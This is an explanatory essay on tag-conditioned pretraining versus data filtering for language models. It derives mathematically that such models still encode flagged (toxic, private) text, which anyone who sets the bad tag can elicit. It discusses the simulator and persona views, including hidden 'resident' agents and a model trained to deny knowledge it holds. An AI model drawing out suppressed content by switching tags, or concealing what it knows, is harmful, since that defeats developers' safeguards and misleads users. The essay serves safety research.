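# Tag-conditioned language models as simulators of every tagged distribution

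## Filtering, tagging and conditional training

In conditional training, developers attach special tokens, or tags, to stretches of a language model's training text and later use the same tokens to choose what kind of text the model writes. Developers have used it to control style and subject matter, and also to handle text they do not want the model to imitate, such as insults, private addresses and badly written code. The more familiar approach is to delete such text. A model that never saw an insult and a model that saw thousands of them under a warning tag may write equally politely in ordinary use, but they have learned different things, and whether some safety designs work depends on that difference.

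### From raw text to an assistant

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. In next-token prediction, a training program feeds the network real text and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

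Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in large amounts of text, mostly from the web. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) continued training one model that had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by further training on example conversations (fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards outputs that people rate highly. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and post-training, for reasoning or specialist subjects.

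Next-token prediction trains a model to imitate whatever is in its training text, and web text contains falsehoods, abuse and people's phone numbers. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) calls the objective misaligned for this reason. Developers usually try to fix the problem with post-training, but *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training mostly hides what the model learned in pretraining, and that even harmless fine-tuning afterwards can bring the old behaviour back. If that is right, it makes more sense to intervene in the pretraining text.

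### Two treatments for flagged text

Filtering and conditional training both begin with a classifier, a program that scores text for some property. Text that the classifier marks as unwanted is called flagged text, and the rest is called clean text. The property is often toxicity, but the procedure works the same way for other properties. For example, a developer who wanted a system with little knowledge of people could have the classifier flag text about them.

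Filtering deletes flagged text before training. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the common way to filter for quality, which is to train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from the bulk of the web, score every document, and keep the top fraction. Filters for harm work similarly. For one of its comparison models, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) drops every document with a safety score of 3 or more, where higher means more harmful. Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous capability. Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as dropping documents did, and harmed other abilities less.

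Developers filter pretraining data so that the model never learns a harmful capability. Adversaries can easily bypass most measures added after pretraining, as Rathi and Radford point out, but they can't unlock a capability that never formed. Filtering's success depends on the classifier. *DETER* (2026) notes that documents the classifier misses stay in the pretraining text, and the model learns from them as usual. Deleting a document also removes everything else it contained.

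Tagging keeps the flagged text in the training data and marks it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, hoped tagging would let a model learn from undesirable text without imitating it in use. The model still gets vocabulary, facts and variety from the text, while the tag separates the unwanted manner from the rest. Rallio (2023), in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, a note from the open-source group LAION, compares such tags to film ratings and to the "spoiler" and "not suitable for work" labels on web forums. The comparison is apt in that a film rating also leaves the film in the archive.

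### The recipe

The standard example is an experiment by Korbak and colleagues, who trained small models (124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2) on 3.3 billion tokens each. They targeted three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. The procedure has four steps.

1. Split every document into segments, which are sentences for prose and lines for code, and have a classifier give each segment a score. For toxicity the score came from Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments. For personal information and code, detectors counted the violations per character.
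2. Put a tag in front of each segment: a good tag if the score reaches a chosen threshold, a bad tag if it does not. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a tag, because this slightly improved the model's general ability.
3. Train on everything, flagged segments included, by ordinary next-token prediction.
4. To generate, start the text with a good tag and set the probability of the bad tag to zero.

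The last step needs the block because the tags are part of the text the model learned to predict. Without it, the model would sometimes end a sentence with a bad tag, in places where flagged sentences tended to follow in training, and then continue with the kind of text that follows that tag. For code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the bad tag, let the model write a good tag before each new line, and removed the good tags afterwards. For toxicity and personal information, they blocked both tags, so only the opening sentence follows a good tag. Every later sentence is like the untagged 1%, which came from both good and bad text, so an ideal predictor would have to rely on the acceptable sentences already written. Even so, the average toxicity of the output was about an order of magnitude lower than with ordinary pretraining.

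The same experiment included a filter that averaged the scores over each document, dropped documents whose average was too low, and repeated the rest until the model had seen the same number of tokens. This filter would keep or drop a forum thread with nine civil sentences and one slur as a whole, while conditional training would keep the thread with nine good tags and one bad one.

### Where control tokens come from

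The method has two precursors, one in text generation and one in reinforcement learning. The first is CTRL, a Salesforce model with 1.63 billion parameters. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a "control code" in front of each training text to name its source or kind, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. They adapted the idea from earlier systems that used codes to switch between tasks. The model learns $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text $x$ given its code $c$, instead of $p(x)$. Given the prompt "A knife", it wrote about screaming and a spider under the Horror code, and "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" under the Reviews code. Adding a rating to the Reviews code let the same model write either good or bad reviews, with praise at 5.0 and a "complete waste of money" at 1.0.

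CTRL can also rank the likely sources of a passage. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code $c$ given a passage $x$ is $p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$, so Keskar and colleagues gave all codes equal prior weight and ranked them by how probable each made the passage. For the opening lines of Shakespeare's sonnets, the top source was Project Gutenberg, the library of old books. The ranking was sensitive to small changes, and removing a full stop could reorder it. It is possible only because a single set of weights holds a usable probability for the passage under each code.

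In reinforcement learning, a system normally learns to predict reward and then acts to get more of it. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input. The network learns by imitation which action led to which reward, using past experience that may be poor, and the user then asks for a high reward. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes setting the requested reward to its maximum when the model is used. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this approach to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They trained on sequences of states and actions, with each step labelled with the total reward still to come, called the return. In their toy example, the training data were random walks on a graph, with no expert demonstrations, and the model found shortest paths when asked for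 the highest return.

Chen and colleagues also tried the equivalent of filtering, training models to imitate only the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. Their own model, trained on all the data, was competitive with the best of these in most environments. They concluded that it can imitate a particular subset after learning the whole distribution. Korbak and colleagues name both lines of work as precedents for their method, which uses a good tag where the earlier work used a high return.

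### Variants

Developers have since changed nearly every part of the method, including how much text each tag covers. CTRL's source codes apply to everything from a given source, while Rallio's tags apply to a whole training example and come with a short synopsis. Korbak and colleagues report that tagging single sentences or lines worked substantially better for their purpose, which makes sense if most flagged sentences appear in otherwise acceptable documents.

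Tag position also varies. Maini and colleagues insert copies of a single harmfulness tag at random positions in each flagged passage, amounting to 5% of its length, or about 50 tags per 1,000 tokens, and leave clean text untagged. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried putting the tag after the document, where the model can't use it while reading the text and has to predict it instead.

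Developers also choose whether the model must predict the tag or only read it. Korbak and colleagues train the model to predict its tags, which is why they have to block them. Maini and colleagues use tag predictions to steer generation. Their program keeps several candidate continuations, looks one token ahead, and discards the half in which the harmfulness tag is most probable. This works only because the model has learned what flagged text looks like. Other developers leave the tag out of the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, so the model learns to use the tag to predict the text but isn't trained to produce the tag. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tests such read-only tags on artificial grammars with two options at each of five levels, where a full set of tags narrows the possible sources by a factor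 of 32. Some developers use both methods at different stages of training. Cui and colleagues have the model predict five-step quality labels, or short written critiques, during pretraining but only read them in fine-tuning. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the open model of that name, which has 196 billion parameters, predicted its tags for about 3.8 trillion tokens and only read them from then on.

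The tags on Step 3.5 Flash describe content type, language, domain and source, not harm. Source tags are easy to add because web text comes with an address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) prefixed each document with its web domain for the first 90% of training, then dropped the prefixes for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ordinary training with a third less data. Scrambled addresses worked just as well, from which Gao and colleagues infer that the tags mainly help by grouping documents by source. A tag therefore doesn't need a meaning of its own, because the model learns what it means from the text that follows it.

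The addresses also steer the model's output. Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense with the address of a trivia site in front of the question, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also helped. The tags that steer best are not necessarily the ones that speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared addresses and quality scores with topic and format labels, which gave better control than addresses did. In later experiments by Fan and colleagues, only fine-grained tags in front of the text sped up learning, and a three-level quality score did not. A plain good-or-bad tag is coarser still, so the reason to use one has to be control rather than faster training.

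### The argument

The tagged distribution for a tag $c$ is $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of each text $x$ among texts that carry that tag. A model trained with a good tag and a bad tag must learn two such distributions. The argument examined here starts from three premises.

1. The training loss rewards learning the distribution behind every tag. Flagged text counts towards the loss like any other text, so a model that predicts it badly pays for that.
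2. Trained models largely do learn these distributions. Given a tag, they write text much like the text that carried it.
3. Setting a tag changes the model's input and leaves its weights as they were. Blocking the bad tag leaves them alone too, because the block is a rule in the program that draws the tokens.

A conditionally trained model writes clean text under the good tag, but its weights still hold the information needed to write flagged text. The tag selects which distribution the model generates from without removing the other. Some researchers describe a language model as a simulator, which continues any text as its likely source would and has no single character of its own. In those terms, the tag determines which author the model simulates, and anyone who can set the other tag can make the model simulate the author of the flagged text.

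## Why the training loss teaches every tagged distribution

The argument's first premise is that the training loss rewards learning the distribution behind every tag. This follows from a short calculation, which assumes only that the network takes a tag and some text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

### The loss, tag by tag

The loss on each training token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 nats. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and the loss on a whole text $x$ with tag $c$ is $-\log q(x \mid c)$, where $q$ is the model's probability. Keskar and colleagues wrote the loss for CTRL in this form.

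Let $p(c)$ be the share of training texts that carry tag $c$, and $p(x \mid c)$ the tagged distribution. The expected loss is then

$$L(q) = \sum_c p(c) \sum_x p(x \mid c)\,\big[-\log q(x \mid c)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting $\log p(x \mid c)$ inside the brackets splits the loss for each tag into two parts:

$$L(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\big[H_c + D_c(q)\big]$$

$$H_c = -\sum_x p(x \mid c)\log p(x \mid c), \qquad D_c(q) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}$$

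$H_c$ is the entropy of the tagged distribution, which measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. $D_c(q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the tagged distribution, the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, because $\log t \le t - 1$ for any positive number $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Setting $t = q(x \mid c)/p(x \mid c)$ and averaging over the texts that carry the tag gives $-D_c(q) \le 0$, with equality only if the two distributions are the same.

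Training can't change the entropies, so it can only reduce the divergences. Because the tag is part of the input, a flexible enough model can bring the divergence for one tag to zero without changing the others. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only when $q(x \mid c) = p(x \mid c)$ for every tag with $p(c) > 0$. A tag's share affects how much a mismatch adds to the loss, but not where the minimum is. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities.

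$D_c$ is a sum of divergences between the true and predicted probabilities of the next token, averaged over the openings that occur in text with tag $c$. At the minimum, the model therefore predicts the true probabilities of the next token after any opening that occurs in flagged text, which is all a program needs to generate flagged text.

A tag that never occurs in training has $p(c) = 0$ and no term in the loss. If untagged documents never occur, the loss has no term for them either. Gao and colleagues trained one model only on documents with web addresses in front and tested it without addresses. It scored 28.8% on hard school science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained the ordinary way. Their final stretch of training without addresses and the 1% of sentences that Korbak and colleagues left untagged both put untagged text in the training data, so the model learns a distribution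 for it too.

### An example with two symbols

Suppose that each text is a single symbol, either ordinary or unwanted, and that each carries its own tag. Of the tags, 90% are clean and 10% flagged. The unwanted symbol has probability 0.01 in clean text and 0.60 in flagged text. Without tags, a reader of the corpus would meet it with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.069$$

Three models that a developer might imagine coming out of training do very differently on the loss:

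| Model | Probability of the unwanted symbol, clean tag | Probability of the unwanted symbol, flagged tag | Loss (nats per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both tagged distributions | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.251 |
| Writes clean text under either tag | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.327 |

Using the tag lowers the loss by about 0.13 nats per symbol, which is more than half. Nearly three quarters of that reduction (0.096 nats) comes from the flagged tenth of the corpus, where the mixture is furthest from the true distribution. A developer worried about flagged text would want the model in the last row, since nobody could get flagged text out of it by changing the tag. But that model has the highest loss of the three, so training on tagged text moves the weights away from it.

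The 0.13-nat reduction in loss depends on every symbol having its own tag. In a longer text under a single tag, the opening usually reveals the tag, and the reduction over the whole text can't exceed the tag's entropy, which is 0.33 nats for a 90–10 split. For a document of a thousand tokens, that is at most 0.00033 nats per token. The flagged distribution still matters to the loss of a real model. A model trained without tags has to predict the same flagged documents, and it can do so only by inferring the kind of document from its opening and learning how such documents continue. A conditionally trained model would therefore have learned most of what it knows about flagged text in ordinary pretraining too, and the tag adds a way to request that text.

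### Filtering and unlikelihood training

Filtering changes the loss itself. Korbak and colleagues write their filter as a loss that is zero for every dropped document. If the filter catches everything, what remains is

$$L_{\text{filter}}(q) = H_{\text{clean}} + D_{\text{clean}}(q)$$

In the example, this loss has its minimum at 0.01 and does not include the figure 0.60. With real text, minimising the loss determines the model's probabilities after every opening that occurs in clean text, but not after other openings. If a user types the first half of an insult that never occurs in clean text, the network still outputs probabilities for the next token, but these depend on how it generalises from clean text, and no term in the loss would correct them.

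Models can generalise quite far from filtered text. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on text with the medical tokens removed could still reliably tell medical text from other text, almost as well as a model trained on everything, and the gap closed as the models grew. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found a limit when filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked the unwanted knowledge, and it was hard to put back, whereas experiments with filtering toxic text had not produced such durable results. The paper's hypothesis is that toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. A model can learn rudeness from clean text about anger and quarrels, but it can't work out a laboratory protocol that way. So removal by filtering looks achievable for some kinds of flagged text and doubtful for others.

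Unlikelihood training, another method that Korbak and colleagues compared, keeps the flagged text but trains the model to give it less probability. Each token in a clean segment adds the usual $\log q$ to the quantity that training maximises, while each token in a flagged segment adds $\alpha \log(1 - q)$, which is largest when the model gives that token zero probability. The weight $\alpha$ was 1 for toxicity and personal information and 0.01 for code. The loss has a term for flagged text, but matching that text's distribution doesn't minimise the loss.

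The minimum also differs from the clean distribution. In the two-symbol example, with $\alpha = 1$ and no tags, the loss is lowest when the unwanted symbol has probability 0.049, which is below the 0.069 of ordinary training but well above the 0.01 of filtering. This happens because 40% of the symbols in flagged text are ordinary ones, and the method lowers their probability too. With only two symbols, any probability taken from the ordinary one goes to the unwanted one. A real vocabulary spreads that probability over tens of thousands of tokens, so the effect must be much weaker there, though abusive sentences also consist mostly of ordinary words.

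### The unfiltered corpus inside a tagged model

So far the tag has been something that the model reads. Korbak and colleagues also train the model to predict it. For a text with one tag, the loss becomes $-\log q(c) - \log q(x \mid c)$, and by the same reasoning its minimum lies at the joint distribution of tags and texts, $p(c, x) = p(c)\,p(x \mid c)$. Adding up the joint distribution over the tags gives the probability of the text whatever its tag:

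$$\sum_c p(c)\,p(x \mid c) = p(x)$$

This marginal distribution is the distribution of the unfiltered corpus. In the example, it gives the 0.069 from before. A conditionally trained model at the minimum of the training loss has therefore learned everything that ordinary pretraining on the same text would have taught it, including slurs and phone numbers.

When every sentence has its own tag, the sum runs over all possible sequences of tags, and a ten-sentence document has 1,024 of them. To sample from the result without computing the sum, it is enough to lift the block on the bad tag, let the model write its own tag before each sentence, and delete the tags afterwards. At the minimum of the training loss, the documents produced this way would be statistically indistinguishable from the raw corpus. A model trained only to read tags, not to write them, hasn't learned how common each tag is.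 For whole-document tags, a program can make up for this with a single number, the frequency of the flagged tag. In the example, it would set that tag one time in ten.

A real model doesn't necessarily do this averaging by itself when the tag is missing. After an opening $x_{<i}$, the right prediction without a tag is

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_c p(c \mid x_{<i})\,p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

so the model has to infer the tag from the opening and weigh its tagged predictions accordingly. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tested this on its artificial grammars. One model saw all five tags on half of its training sequences and blanks on the other half, while a comparison model saw only blanks. On sequences without tags, the two had about the same average loss. But when each had to complete a sequence from its first five symbols, the comparison model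 produced a grammatical result 81% of the time and the tag-trained model never did. From the first 25 symbols, the figures were 82% and 83%. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations showed the reason: after five symbols, the activations of the tag-trained model held almost no information about which tags applied.

The experiment does not contradict the first premise, since the tag-trained model's loss was much lower when it was given tags. It had learned to use them, and had become worse at guessing them from little evidence. But the experiment also shows that an average loss can hide a complete failure on the first few tokens of every sequence. That failure made no significant difference to the average because most tokens come later.

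### A classifier of flagged text

The model's probabilities for a text under each of the two tags also form a classifier. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{flagged} \mid x) = \frac{p(\text{flagged})\,q(x \mid \text{flagged})}{p(\text{flagged})\,q(x \mid \text{flagged}) + p(\text{clean})\,q(x \mid \text{clean})}$$

In the example, a text that shows the unwanted symbol is flagged with probability $0.06/0.069$, or about 0.87. Before the text is read, the odds that it is flagged are 1 to 9. The unwanted symbol is 60 times as likely in flagged text as in clean text, so seeing it raises the odds to 60 to 9. If a longer text under one tag showed the symbol twice, the odds would be 400 to 1. Seeing an ordinary symbol instead multiplies the odds by about 0.4. CTRL ranks likely sources in the same way, but with many tags instead of two.

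Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used this calculation to control another model. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on text with two codes, one for a desired property and one for its opposite. While a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 generated text, the small model computed, for each candidate next token, the probability that the resulting text belonged to the desired class. The program then favoured the tokens that scored well. This takes two passes through the small model per step, one under each code, whereas a similar model that classified text directly would need a separate pass for each of the 20,000 or more candidates. The method made the larger model significantly less toxic. It depends on a model that can write toxic text, because half of the calculation is the probability of each token under the toxic code.

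Contrasting the codes also cancels whatever they share. Krause and colleagues trained a small model on film reviews, and it tended to predict film-review words under both codes. When they generated from it directly, it turned almost any prompt into a film review. Contrasting the codes removed that tendency and left the difference between praise and complaint.

A model trained only to predict text is a usable classifier but not the best available. Krause and colleagues expected it to fall short on large datasets, so they added a second loss that rewards correct classification. This raised accuracy but worsened the fit to the text. The trade-off makes sense because classification depends on the ratio of two probabilities, and a model can predict both kinds of text quite well and still get the ratio wrong. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Generative or Discriminative?*,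 using nine datasets, including one of hate speech. They trained transformers from scratch on texts with the label in front, then gave each new text the label under which it was most probable. With 12 layers and few training examples, this method beat a standard classifier, but its advantage shrank as examples were added, and the standard classifier did better on the full datasets.

A developer who tags text already has a classifier, so a second one derived from the model's two distributions is useful mainly as evidence of what the model has learned. Since this classifier can be no better than those distributions, where it works, the model must have learned at least how flagged text differs from clean text.

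### How much of the distribution a real model learns

The derivation applies at the minimum of the expected loss, which no real model reaches. The claim that a model learns the "full distribution" behind every tag is therefore an idealisation. It fails in several ways, but in each case a weaker claim still holds.

Training data are finite. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, bound the resulting error. They measure it by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the truth give to any set of texts. For a model that fits $n$ tagged texts as well as its design allows, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

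$$\sum_c p(c)\,\mathrm{TV}_c \le 3\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\log N + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

$\mathrm{TV}_c$ is the error for tag $c$, and $N$, the bracketing number, measures how many distinguishable sets of distributions the model could express. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of text. It applies to the average error over tags, weighted by each tag's share of the texts, so the error for a tag on 10% of the texts can be up to ten times the average.

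Rare tags get help from common ones. Flagged and clean text share a language, and most of what a model learns about grammar and the world from one applies to the other. Wang and colleagues compare a single model trained on all sources with a separate model for each. With $K$ sources, the ratio of the two error bounds is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ runs from 0 for sources with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. For two sources the bound can fall by at most 29%. In their experiments, image models trained on several categories at once produced better pictures than models trained on one category each. No one should read the bound as a prediction for language models, since the theory covers simpler networks and assumes that the model can express the true distribution exactly. Its direction is informative all the same: data on one tag improve the fit to similar ones.

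A network of limited capacity may be unable to match every tagged distribution at once. The loss still splits by tag, but its minimum becomes a compromise in which any improvement on one tag would be outweighed by larger increases in loss on the others. In an extreme case, Kasa and colleagues found that label-first transformers with a single layer classified little better than chance, and more data didn't help. Current language models are much larger, and two recent results suggest that training on poor text doesn't greatly reduce what they learn from other text. Cui and colleagues trained models on the top tier of their quality-tagged data, the top two tiers, or the top three. Adding the lower tiers improved performance at every level of compute, and by more at the higher levels. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested a range of filters, one of which keeps only 13% of the text,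 and found pretraining surprisingly resilient to the text that such filters remove. Both results measure general performance rather than how closely the models match the distribution of low-quality text, though the gain from adding the lower tiers would be hard to explain if the models had learned nothing from them.

A model with limited capacity may not reach the minimum loss, but one that comes close will still write recognisably flagged text under the flagged tag. Suppose a model's average loss in the two-symbol example is within 0.005 nats of the minimum. Even if the whole excess falls on the flagged tenth of the text, the divergence there is at most 0.05 nats. The model's probability for the unwanted symbol under the flagged tag must then lie between about 0.44 and 0.74, compared with a true probability of 0.60.

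That guarantee disappears when the tag is very rare. If only one text in a thousand were flagged, a model that wrote clean text under both tags would have a loss just 0.002 nats per symbol higher than one that had learned the flagged distribution, well within the same tolerance. But a small share can still be a lot of text. One thousandth of the 18 trillion tokens used to train Cui and colleagues' starting model is 18 billion, more than five times what Korbak and colleagues used to train each of their models from scratch. For tags on that scale, the model will probably learn the distribution late and roughly, drawing much of it from similar text.

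The training loss rewards learning individual facts even less. Suppose a ten-digit phone number occurs once in a corpus of 3.3 billion tokens. A model that guesses the digits at random incurs a loss of about 23 nats on it, or 0.000000007 nats per token of training. The loss does reward learning that phone numbers follow certain patterns and turn up in certain places, because that helps predict every phone number in the corpus. Whether the model retains this particular number is largely a matter of chance, although, as Korbak and colleagues point out, language models sometimes reproduce training text word for word, and larger ones forget less of it. A developer therefore can't assume either that a conditionally trained model knows a rare fact from flagged text or that it doesn't. The loss rewards general knowledge of how people talk, bargain or take offence much more, because it helps predict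 text in millions of documents.

Finally, training finds good weights but not the best ones, and the model needs time to learn what a tag means. When Korbak and colleagues added tags to a model halfway through its pretraining, its general ability and the acceptability of its output both got worse for the first 100 million tokens. Developers can't calculate the remaining divergence from the loss, because the entropy of real text is unknown. But they can measure how much the divergence has fallen, because that entropy doesn't change during training. If the loss on fresh flagged text under the flagged tag falls by a tenth of a nat per token, the divergence from the flagged distribution has fallen by the same amount.

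## What it means for a model to contain a simulated author

A model that has learned the distribution of flagged text can write more of it. People often describe this ability by saying that the model still contains the author of that text, a phrase that comes from the simulator view of language models. The phrase can mean very different things, from a fact about the model's weights to the presence of a hidden agent that could become active.

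### A rule for continuing text

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a pretrained language model is a simulator. Its next-token probabilities act as a rule, and applying the rule repeatedly produces a text, much as applying the laws of physics repeatedly to a starting state would produce a history of the world. Janus distinguished simulators from the systems that early writers on AI safety mostly imagined, which were agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions and genies that carry out orders. Given a question, a pretrained model may answer it, but it may also add three more questions, because lists of questions are common documents.

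One language model can continue a villain's monologue, a love letter or a tide table, just as the same laws of physics apply to people and rocks. Janus called the things such a model simulates simulacra, and a simulated author is a simulacrum that writes or speaks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) took up the idea and compared a chatbot built on such a model to a performer in improvised theatre. The chatbot has no fixed character at the start, and each new line narrows the range of characters it might be playing.

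Janus also claimed that self-supervised training, in which the text itself supplies the right answers, aims at Bayes-optimal conditional inference. An ideal predictor would use the opening of a text, and how common each kind of text is, to infer the likely sources and predict what they would write next. Training aims at this because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

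Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, wrote the idea as a formula. Let $h$ be a conversation so far, $u$ the next turn, and $z$ the state of the person speaking, including mood, beliefs and goals. Then

$$p(u \mid h) = \int p(u \mid h, z)\,p(z \mid h)\,dz$$

The training data doesn't label the states, so a model that predicts well has to act as if it had inferred them, giving each possible state a weight $p(z \mid h)$ and averaging over what people in those states would write. To test how close real models come to this, Kang and colleagues had several models generate the next turn in about a thousand Reddit conversations, eight times each, and did the same with two collections of chats between people and AI systems. They scored the results with MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when two sets of text have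 similar distributions. Pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 against what people had written.

A tag $c$ enters the formula as one more piece of context:

$$p(u \mid h, c) = \int p(u \mid h, z, c)\,p(z \mid h, c)\,dz$$

Conditioning on a tag changes the weight given to each possible writer, because the tag is evidence about the writer's state. It also limits each writer to sentences that the classifier would have given that tag, because the classifier chose the tag by reading the sentence.

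Suppose that people on a forum are calm 80% of the time and angry 20% of the time, and that the classifier flags 1% of the sentences they write when calm and 40% of those they write when angry. Under the flagged tag, the probability that the writer is angry rises from 20% to 91%. Under the clean tag it falls only to 13%, because that tag still covers most of what people write when angry and excludes only the worst sentences.

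### Encoded, active and resident authors

"The model contains the author" can mean at least three things.

A model's weights *encode* an author if some short input, such as a tag, makes the model assign roughly the true probabilities to the author's text. Encoding is a property of the stored weights, so it holds even when nobody is running the model.

An author is *active* while a program is generating text from that author's distribution. A story with dialogue may have several active authors. Any moral concern about simulated people would start with active authors.

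Finally, an author may be *resident*, meaning that an agent with that author's goals persists inside the model while the program generates something else. A resident author of abusive text would still be present when the model is given the clean tag, and might steer polite conversations towards a quarrel.

A model can encode an author without currently simulating one, just as the physics of the atmosphere allows hurricanes all year round, even on days when no hurricane exists. The argument about tags requires only that authors be encoded in this sense. Its premises concern the loss, the distributions that the model learns, and the fact that a tag doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't assume anything about goals.

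The word "short" in the definition of encoding matters because a long enough prompt can get almost anything out of a capable model. A user who pastes in ten pages of insults will probably get an eleventh page, even from a model trained on filtered text, but the user has supplied much of the information. A choice between two tags supplies one bit, so everything else about flagged text, including its vocabulary, targets and rhythm, has to come from the weights. The weights must hold more information when the prompt supplies less, so encoding is a matter of degree.

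Ordinary pretraining gives little reason to expect resident authors. The model's predictions never become part of the text it trains on, so no prediction can make later text more favourable. The loss also doesn't reward good outcomes for the characters. In the example given by *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023), enemies are bad for a story's hero, but a good predictor still predicts them because stories have enemies. Bereska and Gavves still consider sufficiently capable simulated agents potentially dangerous, and they expect reinforcement learning to turn simulators into agents.

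*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a range of views on where an AI assistant's agency lies. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine and only the characters it runs have goals. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster that internet drawings show behind a friendly mask, the model itself is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes. Even if that view were right, the author of the flagged text would be another character the agent plays, not the agent itself. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is correct, but the argument about tags does not depend on the answer.

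A third view comes closest to tagging. It holds that post-training gives the model a simple "router" that chooses between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the model's weights would still encode Alice and what she knows about the Games.

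### Where tags and authors come apart

Talk of "the author of the flagged text" suggests that each tag has its own group of people behind it. That is rarely true.

The same person writes civil sentences and insulting ones, often in the same message, so tagging each sentence, as in the experiment of Korbak and colleagues, sorts texts rather than people. The simulator view can largely accommodate this, because the hidden variable in Kang and colleagues' formula is a state that a person can be in, and people change state. But the simulated author behind the flagged tag is then a composite of everyone who wrote flagged sentences, at the moments when they wrote them. The clean tag selects whatever the classifier did not flag, including the polite sentences of bullies and swindlers. A developer who wants a trustworthy author therefore needs a classifier for trustworthiness, which is much harder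 to build than one for rude words.

Filtering has the same limitation, because deleting a bully's insults leaves the bully's other sentences in the corpus, and those may still reveal how that person thinks.

Quotation causes a different problem, since a newspaper report on online abuse may quote the abuse, and a history book may quote a war criminal. If tags cover whole documents, the quotation is tagged clean along with the text around it, so the clean distribution includes that voice wherever a clean author would quote it. If tags cover sentences, the classifier can flag the quotation alone, but the surrounding sentences still show who says such things, when, and how others react. In both cases the model has to represent the quoted speaker as well as the author quoting them. To continue a novel, for example, it has to predict both how the villain speaks and what the novelist would have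 happen to the villain.

Real models learn from quotations. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a search for internal features of GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The researchers trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's underlying pretrained model. One pattern responded most strongly to quotations from characters whom the context marked as morally dubious. Its top examples included German airmen secretly recorded in the Second World War as they laughed about firing on crowds, and a schemer in fan fiction. The airmen's words come from an account that describes the transcripts as harrowing, and a sensible person might well tag such a document as clean.

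The third case matters for designs that depend on a system knowing little about people. If a classifier flags text about humans, the unflagged text still has human authors. A textbook proof skips the steps its author expected readers to find easy. Software error messages show what programmers think users will get wrong. Even an article on bridge design reflects what people consider worth building and which risks they accept. A model that predicts such text well has learned something about the people who wrote it.

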